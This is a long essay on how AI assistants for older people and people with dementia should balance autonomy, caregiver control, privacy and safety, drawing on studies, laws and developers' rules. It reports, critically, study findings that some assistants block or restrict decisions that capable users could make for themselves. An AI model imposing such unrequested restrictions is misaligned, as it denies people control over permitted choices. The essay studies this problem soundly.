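An older user can give her caregiver the power to make decisions for her. A lasting power of attorney for property and money lets him manage her accounts, and he can use it while she still has capacity if she gives permission. A separate one covers health and welfare, and he can use it only for decisions she can no longer make. If she signed neither and has lost capacity, a court can make the decision or appoint a deputy. The deputy has only the powers granted by the court's order and may not take over decisions she can still make.

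English law protects relatives and others who give everyday care, even without any of these papers, if they reasonably believe the person cannot decide for herself and they act in her best interests. Any restraint must also be necessary to prevent harm to her and in proportion to that harm. A husband who has software lock his wife in when he goes out is restraining her and needs to meet that standard, even if the app's settings allow it.

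American rules vary by state but follow a similar pattern. A person can sign a power of attorney that lets someone else manage her money, and she can name someone to make health decisions if she becomes unable to. Signing these documents normally doesn't stop her from making her own decisions while she still can. A court-appointed guardian can take decisions away from her, though courts are supposed to remove only the rights they must.

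Legal authority is therefore divided by type of decision, while a password usually gives access to everything. Authority over money might justify a spending limit, but it doesn't entitle a son to read what his mother said about her marriage. Authority over health might justify alerts about falls, once she cannot decide about those herself. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a system that fits the law better than a shared password does. The system checks authority separately for each action, and its makers can update the planning software without silently changing what the user has consented to.

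### What protection feels like to the person protected

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how such controls work in practice. Their 45 participants had cognitive impairment and had recently used AI systems for health questions, memory exercises, daily health management or companionship. Doctors rated the impairment as mild in 22 participants, moderate in 12 and severe in 11.

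The researchers interviewed 31 of these people directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. They learned about the other 14 from caregivers. The paper lists these caregivers as seven doctors and seven relatives in one place, and as six doctors and eight relatives in another. The researchers used the interviews to identify five mechanisms that shape what users can do.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
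|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | The system limits what it will say | A man of 67 asked if his dizziness was serious; it said there were many possible causes and told him to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Another person must interpret or approve | A man of 60 could not change a reminder without a relative's face scan |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | The system prompts the user to think | A man of 72 had lost his medicine; it asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before |
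| Human–AI relationship regulation | The system limits long conversations | It sometimes stops talking to a man of 77 and tells him to do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | The system shows warnings and offers settings | A woman of 71 has a son who decides which settings to turn on |

Only one of the five, prompting the user to think, works by helping him do more for himself. The other four reduce risk by restricting the system or bringing in someone else. Some users liked the restrictions. The man with dizziness trusted the system more because it would not diagnose him.

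But almost everyone with mild impairment, and many people with moderate impairment, also described a conflict with these protections. The same man objected when the system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A 66-year-old woman said that tasks she used to finish alone now took many steps and involved other people, so the features meant to help her had become barriers.

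The man with the reminder, who was 60 and mildly impaired, had assumed he could change it by pressing the button. Instead, the app required family confirmation and then a second person's face. He also found the constant step-by-step questions tiring and said, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." Some check made sense if the reminder was for a drug he had to take at a fixed hour, but the app could have asked him why he wanted the change or warned him about the timing.

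Meng and colleagues conclude that protection can provide necessary safeguards for people with severe impairment while restricting people with mild impairment. The evidence for the restriction is good, because people with mild impairment described it themselves. The evidence for the safeguards is weaker, because all 31 people who spoke for themselves had mild or moderate impairment, and none had severe impairment. The study also did not measure whether any of the mechanisms prevented an accident or a bad decision.

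Caregivers reported few complaints from people with severe impairment. One said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as contentment. The patient may have adapted, or may no longer be able to recognise a restriction and object to it. People in this group also used the systems less, and their caregivers often handled the steps that annoyed other users. One man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at getting so little information, but that it now suited him.

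A company that surveys only caregivers could easily misread such results. Its most restrictive product may score best, because the people it restricts most are the least able to complain. Meng and colleagues suggest relaxing oversight when a user consistently shows sound judgement in low-risk matters, and letting users say which decisions they consider their own. Both measures would have helped the man with the reminder.

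### Who has to agree?

In the reminder app, a relative must approve any change the user proposes, so the family's settings stay in place if the two disagree. ElliQ's makers chose nearly the opposite arrangement. A relative can propose a goal, but it takes effect only if the user approves it.

The user's veto may have exceptions. Berlinger and colleagues write that if a user connects ElliQ to health professionals, those professionals set some goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. But Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, report that ElliQ needs the user's consent even for goals that clinicians recommend. The difference matters to a woman who has decided to stop taking a drug, because if she cannot refuse the reminders, she has to defend her decision every morning, even though she can still skip the tablet.

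A veto over goals also gives her no control over what others learn, which depends on her separate permission to share data. According to Oitzman and Demaitre, ElliQ uses conversations with her, for example about a trip to the market, to score how independently she manages, and Medicaid or long-term care providers can receive the score. Her permission means little unless she knows that a chat about shopping can count as an assessment.

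Requiring family confirmation unfairly restricts users who can decide for themselves. User agreement, however, offers little protection to people who say yes to everything or who have severe dementia and cannot follow the proposal. Most older people have no cognitive impairment, and for them user agreement is clearly the better starting point. A relative who wants family confirmation instead should have to show which decisions the user cannot make and what harm a mistake would cause.

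### Whom should the assistant work for?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other universities asked older people whom an assistant should be loyal to. They showed participants comic-strip scenes of a possible future and discussed each one with them. In one scene, a woman takes her assistant to a medical appointment, and her son later asks it what happened.

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed such scenes to 18 healthy older adults and to ten people in the early stages of cognitive decline, along with their caregivers. Participants expected the assistant to work for the older person at first and to shift gradually towards the caregivers as decline progressed. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would, while those in decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. People without children,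 who had nobody obvious to hand control to, were more willing to give it to the assistant itself.

A later study complicates this. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a caregiver. Those with memory problems wanted an assistant that would speak up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman wanted to write the assistant's role into her legal papers while she still had her faculties. A 73-year-old woman described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid her son would stop loving her if she objected.

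The caregivers wanted to control the assistant themselves because they felt responsible for what happened. A 20-year-old son said he would listen to the assistant but make his own choice.

These wishes conflict less than they seem to. An older woman may be glad for the assistant to take instructions from her daughter about meals and appointments, but still want it to object if the daughter sells the house against her mother's known wishes. "Working for the caregiver" can mean doing a job the older person delegated, or siding with the caregiver when the caregiver's interests conflict with the older person's. The scenes give little reason to think participants wanted the assistant to take the caregiver's side.

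Some participants thought an assistant would make a good go-between because it has no motives of its own. A son could not accuse it of being after the money, as he might accuse a boyfriend. But the assistant would not be neutral if the son had configured it or could switch it off. Participants were giving opinions on imaginary products, and nobody in either study had advanced dementia, so the studies are evidence of what people expect of a handover, not of how one would go.

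The assistant also needs a rule for when to start acting for the caregiver instead of the user. If it starts reporting to a daughter because software has flagged a possible decline in her mother's speech, the mother loses her privacy on weak evidence and may not notice. The mother could instead name the person she wants to take over, list what they may see, and require someone to assess her ability to make the decisions involved before that person takes over. The assistant should then tell her when anything changes, in words she can follow.

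### Secrets that keep people at home

Older people already control what their families know. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people on low incomes who felt their memory or thinking was declining, each with a friend, neighbour or relative who helped them. They interviewed each pair three times over about three weeks.

Many hid their needs from their adult children but told neighbours about them freely. One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and had a catheter, so she needed help getting dressed. Her next-door neighbour came in every morning to help her put on her trousers, and other friends stood in when necessary. Her son knew nothing about this. He had a full-time job and three college-age children, and she wanted to depend on him as little as possible. He was sometimes cross that she had not asked him.

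An assistant that kept her son fully informed would probably have ended an arrangement that worked. It might also have started a conversation about moving her into a home, which many of these participants dreaded. Lee and colleagues give good reason to doubt that everyone involved should see everything, as designers of care technology often assume.

Their visits also showed that secrecy can do harm. The woman left her front door unlocked so that her helpers could get in. Other participants lived among piles of belongings that made a fall more likely, skipped meals and cancelled medical appointments. Neither they nor their helpers talked much about these problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that an assistant could notice such problems early and share information in stages. At first it would give a nearby friend only the information needed for one task, and later it might send a brief summary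 to distant relatives.

That order is sensible, provided the older person chooses the friend and knows about the summary. The researchers deliberately did not ask participants to imagine an assistant, so we don't know whether they would accept one that detected the clutter. Someone who has spent years deciding what to tell whom is unlikely to welcome such an assistant without some persuasion.

### Robots that press and robots that report

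More than ten years ago, researchers on ACCOMPANY, a European project to build a care robot, asked 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom about conflicts of this kind. They were interviewed in 21 focus groups, each made up of older people, relatives who cared for someone, or paid carers. The robot was for people who could still think clearly but were becoming frail, and whose memory was starting to decline.

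In one story, a robot urges a woman called Maria to move about and take her medicine, and visiting health workers can see whether she has done so. Participants mostly accepted reminders about prescribed medicine, but were much less willing to let a robot push people to drink less or eat better. They approved of people trying to persuade Maria as long as she could still say no, but worried about persuasion by a machine that never tires. Some also feared that if the robot refused to fetch Maria a drink to get her to walk to the kitchen, she might go thirsty.

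In another story, Louis often falls and usually gets up by himself. He has stopped the robot from alerting anyone, so he has spent long periods on the floor, which has made more work for his daughters-in-law. Participants gave his wishes less weight in this case, and the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever he wanted.

As a compromise, they proposed that Louis have perhaps ten minutes to get up before the robot raised the alarm. He could choose someone other than his daughters-in-law to receive the alarm, but he could not turn it off completely. Participants were more willing to let health professionals see his data than to let his family see it, and they thought relatives had no right to restrict his online gambling to protect their inheritance.

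Many participants also assumed that Louis or Maria had accepted conditions when the robot arrived, and thought they should keep to them. The researchers took up this idea and recommended an individual agreement, with a trial period and the chance to veto sharing with particular people. They also argued that health workers should not use the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth about her medicine, unless she consents. Patients without robots can fib to their doctors, and people who accept a robot should keep that freedom.

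The stories were written to provoke disagreements about safety and freedom, and the researchers did not count how many people held each view. The findings are still useful because older people and carers discussed the same cases. The paid carers were the least willing to compromise. One group told Louis, a fictional character, that they could not keep supporting him at home unless he accepted alerts.

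### "Don't tell my daughter I fell"

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who lives alone trips on a rug and falls. She gets up, mentions the fall to her AI assistant and asks it not to tell her daughter. What the assistant should do depends on whether she can make this decision, how badly she may be hurt, and what she agreed to earlier.

| | She has a bruise and is walking normally | She hit her head and takes a blood thinner |
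|---|---|---|
| Can decide, no agreement about alerts | Keep it private | Urge her to get medical help and offer to call; do not tell her daughter without permission |
| Can decide, agreed earlier to fall alerts | Ask whether she wants to withdraw the agreement, and respect her answer | Urge medical help first, then settle the question of the alert |
| Cannot decide, no agreement | Tell whoever is responsible for her care | Call for medical help and tell whoever is responsible for her care |
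| Cannot decide, agreed earlier to fall alerts | Send the alert | Call for medical help and send the alert |

If a user can make her own decisions and a fall leaves her with only a bruise, the assistant should keep the fall confidential, even if her daughter is worried. It can still ask whether she felt dizzy beforehand and suggest moving the rug she tripped on. If this is her third fall this month, it should tell her that doctors can often treat the cause, and offer to book an appointment.

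The assistant should not lie for the user. If her daughter asks whether she has fallen, the assistant can reply that it does not pass on what her mother tells it unless her mother agrees. It has to give the same reply when nothing has happened, or the daughter will be able to tell from a refusal that something has.

A blow to the head makes the case more urgent, because blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull. She needs medical care, which her daughter may not be able to give. Many people who hide a fall from their children would accept a call to a nurse or an ambulance, so the assistant should offer those separately from a call to her daughter. The injury may also affect her ability to decide. If she becomes drowsy or confused, or stops answering, the assistant should call the emergency services without waiting for permission. This is soft paternalism, since she is no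 longer making an informed choice. If she remains clear-headed, understands the danger and still refuses, the assistant can ask to check on her again in an hour. Where the law requires a company to alert an emergency contact, she should have learned this when she set up the assistant.

Suppose an older woman agreed last year that the assistant would tell her daughter about every fall, but now she has fallen and wants to keep it private. The ACCOMPANY groups would probably have held her to the agreement. Yet an adult who can give permission can normally take it back, and she may have agreed only because her daughter was standing beside her. The best argument for holding her to it is that her daughter relies on the alerts and may have stopped telephoning every night because of them. If the mother withdraws, her daughter should learn that the alerts are off, so that she can decide whether to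 start ringing again, but she need not learn about the fall. The timing may make her suspicious, which is a reason to agree when they set up the alerts that she will be told if they are turned off.

If the woman has dementia and cannot understand what another fall could do to her, somebody else has to manage that risk. If she agreed earlier who should be told, that agreement is the best guide. Otherwise, the assistant should inform the person who organises her care, who may be a nurse or a son rather than the daughter. That person needs to know when she fell and whether she seemed hurt, not to have a recording of what she said. The assistant must not promise to keep quiet and then report the fall. It can say, "I need to let Anna know so that she can check you're all right."

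The user's reason for wanting secrecy also matters, whatever her capacity to make decisions. She may not want to spoil her daughter's holiday, or she may be afraid of losing her home or afraid of her daughter.

### When the caregiver is the danger

In 2017 Yongjie Yon and colleagues combined 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that about one in six people aged 60 and over had suffered some form of abuse in the previous year, and about one in 15 had suffered financial abuse. Not all the abusers were caregivers, but override helps those who are. A son who is taking his mother's money can see her complaint to a chatbot before anyone else does. He can make himself the only recipient of alerts, block her calls to her sister and tell the assistant to treat her accusations as confusion.

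Legal authority does not solve this, because some attorneys and guardians steal too, but it does make them answerable. In England, the Office of the Public Guardian can investigate an attorney, and in the United States, state adult protective services investigate suspected abuse.

Monitoring can protect a user if her caregiver does not control it. The ACCOMPANY researchers noted that a robot's records might expose poor care, but also that a caregiver could pressure the user into switching the recording off. Permanent recording would prevent that but reduce her privacy, including while someone washes her. The researchers did not decide which risk was worse.

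Some safeguards burden the user less. She could choose a second contact outside the household, and the assistant could tell them both whenever somebody changes the alerts or permissions. It could also show her who has looked at her data. A report that a caregiver may be harming her should never go only to that caregiver. The assistant should also let her ask for help without leaving a transcript that the caregiver can read.

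Software can easily mistake generosity for exploitation. Chang and colleagues (2025) showed participants a scene in which an assistant tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. The assistant is right to tell her first. She may be paying for the niece's degree, in which case a message to the rest of the family would embarrass them both. If she does not remember the payments, or says the niece frightens her, there is reason to involve someone independent. A 68-year-old man in the study wanted the assistant to stay out of money matters altogether because interfering could backfire.

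### What exhausted families can fairly ask

Most caregivers who want some control want it because they are tired. A 76-year-old wife in the 2025 study said that life had become so complicated that she wanted to hand some of it to an affordable helper, so that she and her husband could go to the cinema and enjoy some of the few years they had left. If alerts let a daughter sleep through the night, her mother may be able to stay at home for longer.

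However, more control doesn't always mean less work for caregivers. Another wife said constant alerts would stress her, although she didn't want anything to happen to her husband either. In the study by Meng and colleagues, caregivers often took over the steps that users could not manage. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," one explained. Each approval an app requires is another task for the person who gives it. The man whose reminder needed a face scan had to find a relative first, which delayed them both. None of these interviews measured whether override reduced a family's strain.

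A caregiver's exhaustion does entitle her to decide what help she will give. A daughter may fairly tell her mother that she cannot keep coming at night unless she is told about serious falls. Her mother can accept that, find someone else to come, or risk having nobody. The condition may feel harsh if there is nobody else. The daughter should ask only for what she needs, which is an alert and perhaps a daily sign that her mother is up. But her mother knows the condition and can choose how to respond, which she could not do if her daughter turned on the alerts in secret.

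## What do laws and developers' own rules require?

A daughter can secretly turn on alerts only if the assistant's maker lets her. Mental capacity law applies to the people around an older user, while newer laws have begun to restrict what the companies that make assistants may do. Some AI developers have also published their own rules.

| Law | Telling the user it is a machine | Vulnerable users | Involving other people |
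|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Every user | Guidance, warnings and prompt help for older people; stricter rules for minors | Company must contact a guardian or emergency contact when life or major property is at risk |
| EU AI Act | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age or disability | No duty |
| New York's companion law | At the start and at least every three hours | No special rule | Company must refer users who talk of suicide to a crisis service |
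| California's companion law | If a reasonable person would be misled | Extra rules for minors | Company must refer users who talk of suicide to a crisis service |

None of the four specifies how a chatbot must answer when a user asks whether it is human, as Thongbue Wongbandue asked Meta's chatbot. A company could argue that a notice at the top of the chat is enough. That argument would be weak if the chatbot then claimed to be real, but a rule about direct questions would settle the matter.

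### China dropped its ban on imitating relatives

On 27 December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. They were China's first rules for such services, according to *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026). *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that five government bodies issued the final Interim Measures in April 2026 and that these took effect on 15 July. The two versions treat older users quite differently.

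| | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a user's relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors only |
| Guardian or emergency contact | Required at registration for older users and minors | Companies must ask all users |
| Pop-up reminder that it is AI | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |

Article 15 of the final text is the only one devoted to older users. It requires guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, prompt answers to questions and requests for help, and protection of users' legal rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These requirements would not stop a company from selling the widow a simulation of her dead husband. Other rules, which protect users of every age, would require the company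 to tell her she was talking to AI and forbid it to try to make her dependent or manipulate her into decisions that harm her interests.

The draft ban would have protected her, but it relied on age alone. It would have stopped a healthy man of 70 from talking to a simulation of his late wife, even if he understood exactly what it was, and it would not have protected a woman of 55 with early-onset dementia. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the final Measures for classifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and proposes adding users' mental condition. That would fit the problem better, but companies would then have to find out who has dementia, and software that guesses this from conversation raises many false alarms.

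Article 13, the rule on emergency contacts, is much stricter than Article 15. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a company must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user is facing or has already suffered a major loss of property, or is clearly in a state that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide. The company must protect the user's privacy, but it must make contact whether or not the user agrees.

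This rule might not cover the woman with sepsis, because "I feel unwell" does not clearly signal a threat to life. It would probably cover a woman who tells her chatbot that she has sent her savings to a man she met online, and a quick call to her emergency contact might save some of the money. But if that contact is a son who has been emptying her account, the company would be alerting the thief, and the Measures make no exception for such cases.

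It is also unclear how many of the assistants older people use fall under the Measures. The Measures apply to continuing emotional interaction and exclude services, such as question answering and work assistants, that do not involve it. Most of the Guangzhou users turned to Doubao, a general chatbot, for company. A regulator could treat it as a question-answering service or, for those users, as a companion.

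Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), a small sum for a large technology company. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, but they may be reluctant to because Article 6 encourages companies to expand AI companionship for older people.

### Obvious to whom?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The requirement does not apply if this would be obvious, given the context, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

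Suppose a company sells a plastic tabletop robot with an artificial voice. Any reasonably observant person can see that it is a machine, so the company relies on the exception and gives no notice. A son buys one for his 84-year-old father, who has dementia. The father thinks it is an intercom and that the voice belongs to a woman at the council, and he asks when she will visit. The legal test is whether a hypothetical, well-informed person would make the same mistake. Such a person would not, so the company can argue that it never had to tell the father he was talking to a machine.

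The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, offer him some help. Recital 132 calls on companies to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, to the extent that the system is meant to interact with them. It also calls for notices in formats that disabled people can use. So a company that sells a robot for dementia care should probably give a notice that people with dementia can follow.

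But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and cannot override its articles. A company that advertises its robot to active retired people could also reply that it never intended people with dementia to use it.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort the person's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break the rule without intending to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

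Significant harm is a high threshold. A company has probably not broken this rule if its companion app pleads with a woman with dementia not to leave and she misses one lunch with friends. The case against the company is much stronger if the app does this every day until she has stopped going out. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a care robot that forces older people into activities and seriously harms their mental health. So the ban can also apply to a machine that pressures people for their own good.

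The AI Act does not require a company to contact anyone when a user is in danger. European data protection law allows the company to share health data to protect a user's life if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This exception would cover a user who has become delirious, but not one who is clear-headed and refuses help.

### New York, California and the focus on children

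New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ does all three, so the law presumably applies to it. Every user must get the notice every three hours, whether or not a reasonable person would mistake the system for a human. The man with the tabletop robot would therefore at least hear that nobody was speaking through it.

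California's law took effect in January 2026 and has the same gap as the European one. A company must tell adults that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was. It must always tell users it knows are minors, and by default it must remind them every three hours and suggest a break. A person with dementia may need the reminders just as much. California does let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

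Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including a referral to a crisis service, but the user decides whether to call. Neither law requires the company to tell a relative, and neither gives older adults or people with dementia more protection than other adults.

Lawmakers elsewhere in the United States have also concentrated on children. Washington State, which pays for ElliQ through Medicaid, passed a law on AI companions in 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. It requires notices at the start of an interaction and every three hours, with more frequent notices for minors.

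American and Chinese rules differ in how they protect users, but less than 辛 (2026) suggests in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. The paper compares the New York and California laws with China's draft. It argues that American lawmakers let users decide what relationship they want with a machine and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect them more broadly. But New York requires notices even for users who are in no danger, and China's final Measures dropped the draft's strongest protection for older people.

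### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, promises more about disclosure than any of these laws requires. In *Building responsible AI*, last updated in May 2026, the company promises that its AI will never pose as a human and will be open about what it can and cannot do. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, report that if a user starts treating the robot as human, it will remind her that it is a robot.

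On reliance, the company promises to encourage contact with other people and to limit how often the robot starts a conversation each day. The limit applies only to the robot, so a user who wants to talk all afternoon still can. The company also promises never to use the relationship to sell the user anything. The robot should not bring up a user's medicines when she has a visitor.

The code is weaker on conflicts between a user's wishes and interests. In 2026 the company added a principle that its AI should always act in the user's best interest. Under the same principle, the user's wishes govern the robot's unprompted recommendations "when possible". The code does not specify when that would be impossible or who would decide.

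The company also promises to make sure that the user "truly understands" any data sharing she agrees to. That is a higher standard than most consent forms meet, but it can't always be met for someone with moderate dementia, and the code provides no alternative. Although the company designed ElliQ for older people, the six principles never mention age, dementia or capacity. This avoids treating users as incapable because they are old, but it leaves staff without guidance for users who lack the capacity to decide.

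Nobody outside the company enforces the code directly. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, preferred written principles to an internal "ethics police" that would approve every feature, so a lot depends on the developers' own judgement.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Many assistants run on general models from larger companies, which have their own rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and behaviour it wants from them. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. It should not tell white lies either. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they cannot have it deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human.

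Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and help them find other sources.

The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works well for a retired teacher who likes discussing novels with a chatbot at night. It is much harder to apply to the auditor who now sleeps beside a robot seal, because she had wanted no machine that pretended to be alive and may no longer be able to reflect on her reliance. The constitution gives guidance on users who may be minors, but none specifically on older adults.

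OpenAI's rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), are more like a legal code. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, but the company that builds a product on the model (the "developer") and the user can each override many of the others.

One of OpenAI's root rules forbids the assistant to enter into any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. If a user says she feels lonely tonight, the assistant may offer to talk, but it should not tell her that she is special or that it wishes it could hold her. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue revenue as a goal of its own. The assistant may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

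OpenAI's rule against lying has less authority, and a developer or user can override it with an explicit instruction. By default, it forbids even white lies meant to reduce someone's anxiety. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to conceal which model a product runs on, and the model should comply. OpenAI warns developers that using the model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies.

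OpenAI has since changed its rules, mostly for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added detail on how the model should relate to teenagers and clarified how it should handle false premises. The notes list no equivalent principles for older adults. That is defensible, since most older people need no special treatment, but it leaves people with dementia with only the general rules.

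### Where the rules conflict

If a company built a dementia app and instructed the model to tell a widow who believes her husband is alive that he is working late, Anthropic's constitution would rule this out. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer's instruction would override the ban on lying, but a root rule, which developers cannot override, might still prevent the lie. That rule requires the model to acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming any ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. The widow's belief may well distress her when her husband doesn't come home.

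So OpenAI's rules probably forbid the lie too, but only if the model predicts the distress. OpenAI wrote this rule with delusions and mania in mind, and a developer could argue that it was never meant for dementia. Both companies' rules allow validation, which is the best reply on most of her evenings. Redirection is less certain under OpenAI's rules, which advise the assistant never to change the subject in conversations about mental health. An offer to ring her daughter would fit those rules better after she has had a chance to talk about him.

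The rules conflict more sharply over calling for help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports someone hanging around outside the house at night. OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user to call emergency services, and treats "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping. More generally, the assistant may not go beyond what the user has agreed to, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. China's Measures require nearly the opposite when a user's life is clearly at risk.

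A company could partly reconcile the two by asking the user in advance whom to contact and when, since a call she has agreed to is not overstepping. If she refuses to name anyone, or withdraws her agreement, the conflict returns. After human review, OpenAI may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, but its model may not do so on its own initiative.

It can also be unclear whose rules apply to a single product. Hyodol, the Korean grandchild doll, mixes ChatGPT's replies with its makers' scripts. OpenAI's limits on emotional closeness should apply to the replies, but they do not cover the scripts, so the doll could play a script telling its owner that it missed her all day without breaking OpenAI's rules for the model. She would hear both kinds of speech in the same child's voice and could not tell them apart. Even the model's replies may not stay within the limits,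 since OpenAI acknowledges that its products do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

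## How should an assistant act when a user's wishes conflict with their wellbeing?

An 80-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat tells her assistant that she won't take tonight's dose of the blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke. Developers instruct assistants to respect a user's choices and care about her wellbeing, but these instructions help little when an assistant can't do both. Philosophers and doctors have debated refusals like hers for much longer than developers have, and they offer four main answers.

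### Four answers to a refused pill

The simplest answer is to follow any wish of a competent user, but this can fail her when she has her facts wrong. The assistant would note her refusal and drop the subject, because she knows best how the drug makes her feel and how much risk she will accept to be rid of it. But suppose she is refusing because a neighbour told her that blood thinners are rat poison. This is a half-truth, since one of them, warfarin, was first sold as rat poison. An assistant that says nothing lets her risk a stroke because of it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. Yet even he would have let a bystander pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river and does not want to fall in.

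Alternatively, the assistant could act in her best interests, even if that means pressing her, tricking her or telling her doctor. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends something close to this in *Against Autonomy* (2013), though she is writing about laws, such as a ban on cigarettes. Conly argues that people are often so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that others may sometimes compel them. Most people who skip a blood thinner, for example, do want to avoid a stroke. But somebody has to work out what is best for her. A doctor can estimate her risk of a stroke, but not how much she minds the bruises, or how much she would enjoy pruning her roses without worrying about every scratch. An assistant usually knows even less than the doctor. And if she doesn't want to take the pill, she can easily tell the assistant that she already has.

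Soft paternalists would have the assistant find out why she is refusing, and intervene only if her choice is not informed and voluntary. The assistant would explain what the drug is for if she has forgotten, but stop if she understands the risk and still refuses. This deals with the rat poison and respects her view of the bruises. But hardly any choice is fully informed and voluntary. People make even major decisions, such as buying a house or marrying, while tired or infatuated. If any flaw in her reasoning justifies intervening, soft paternalism allows nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

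The fourth answer, the sliding scale, addresses this weakness by requiring more evidence of capacity as the stakes rise. The assistant would accept a muddled reason for skipping a vitamin but not for skipping a blood thinner. Joel Feinberg, who distinguished soft from hard paternalism, similarly argued that the more likely, serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others are obliged not to interfere.

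### The dignity of risk

Raising the standard for dangerous choices makes it easier to stop people from taking risks, and many disability advocates think this already happens too often. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, popularised the phrase "the dignity of risk" in 1972. The idea is that ordinary life includes the chance of getting hurt, and that protecting someone from every danger also takes away her chance to learn and to be treated as an adult. Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis, who apply this idea to people with cognitive disabilities and argue that they should keep opportunities to make choices and accept reasonable risks.

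The argument is a useful correction because people who try to protect others tend to count only one kind of harm. If a woman of 85 falls on the way to the shops, her family, her doctor and perhaps the maker of her assistant will hear about it. If she stops walking to the shops, nobody records the conversations she didn't have or the strength she lost. An assistant that advises her to stay in whenever the pavement is wet will look safe if only accidents are counted, but it may still make her life worse.

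But this argument depends largely on the word "reasonable", which is too vague to establish which risks qualify. Crossing a wet road may be a reasonable risk for one person but not for another with poor sight. The phrase can also be used to excuse neglect. A council that doesn't want to pay for a carer can say it is respecting a man's right to take risks, when he never wanted to live alone with a dangerous cooker. So the argument applies best to risks that a person has chosen for the sake of something she values, when she has turned down available help.

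### How a sliding scale can turn disagreement into incapacity

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended the sliding scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Anyone who judges capacity can err by overruling a person who can decide or by abandoning a person who can't. The second mistake becomes worse the more harm a choice could do, so it makes sense to guard against it more strictly when more harm is possible.

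But it is also a greater wrong to overrule a capable woman about her heart than about a vitamin. And the person who judges how much is at stake may be the one she disagrees with. A doctor who thinks the blood thinner is vital may test her strictly only when she refuses it, find her answers a little vague and record that she lacks capacity. English law protects unwise decisions, but that protection is weaker than it seems if every unwise decision leads to a stricter test.

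Part of the answer is to require better evidence that the woman can make the decision, without requiring greater ability. She would need to understand the facts equally well for any drug, but the assistant would check her understanding more carefully for the blood thinner, perhaps by asking again in the morning. She could then fail only if the closer check found a gap in her understanding.

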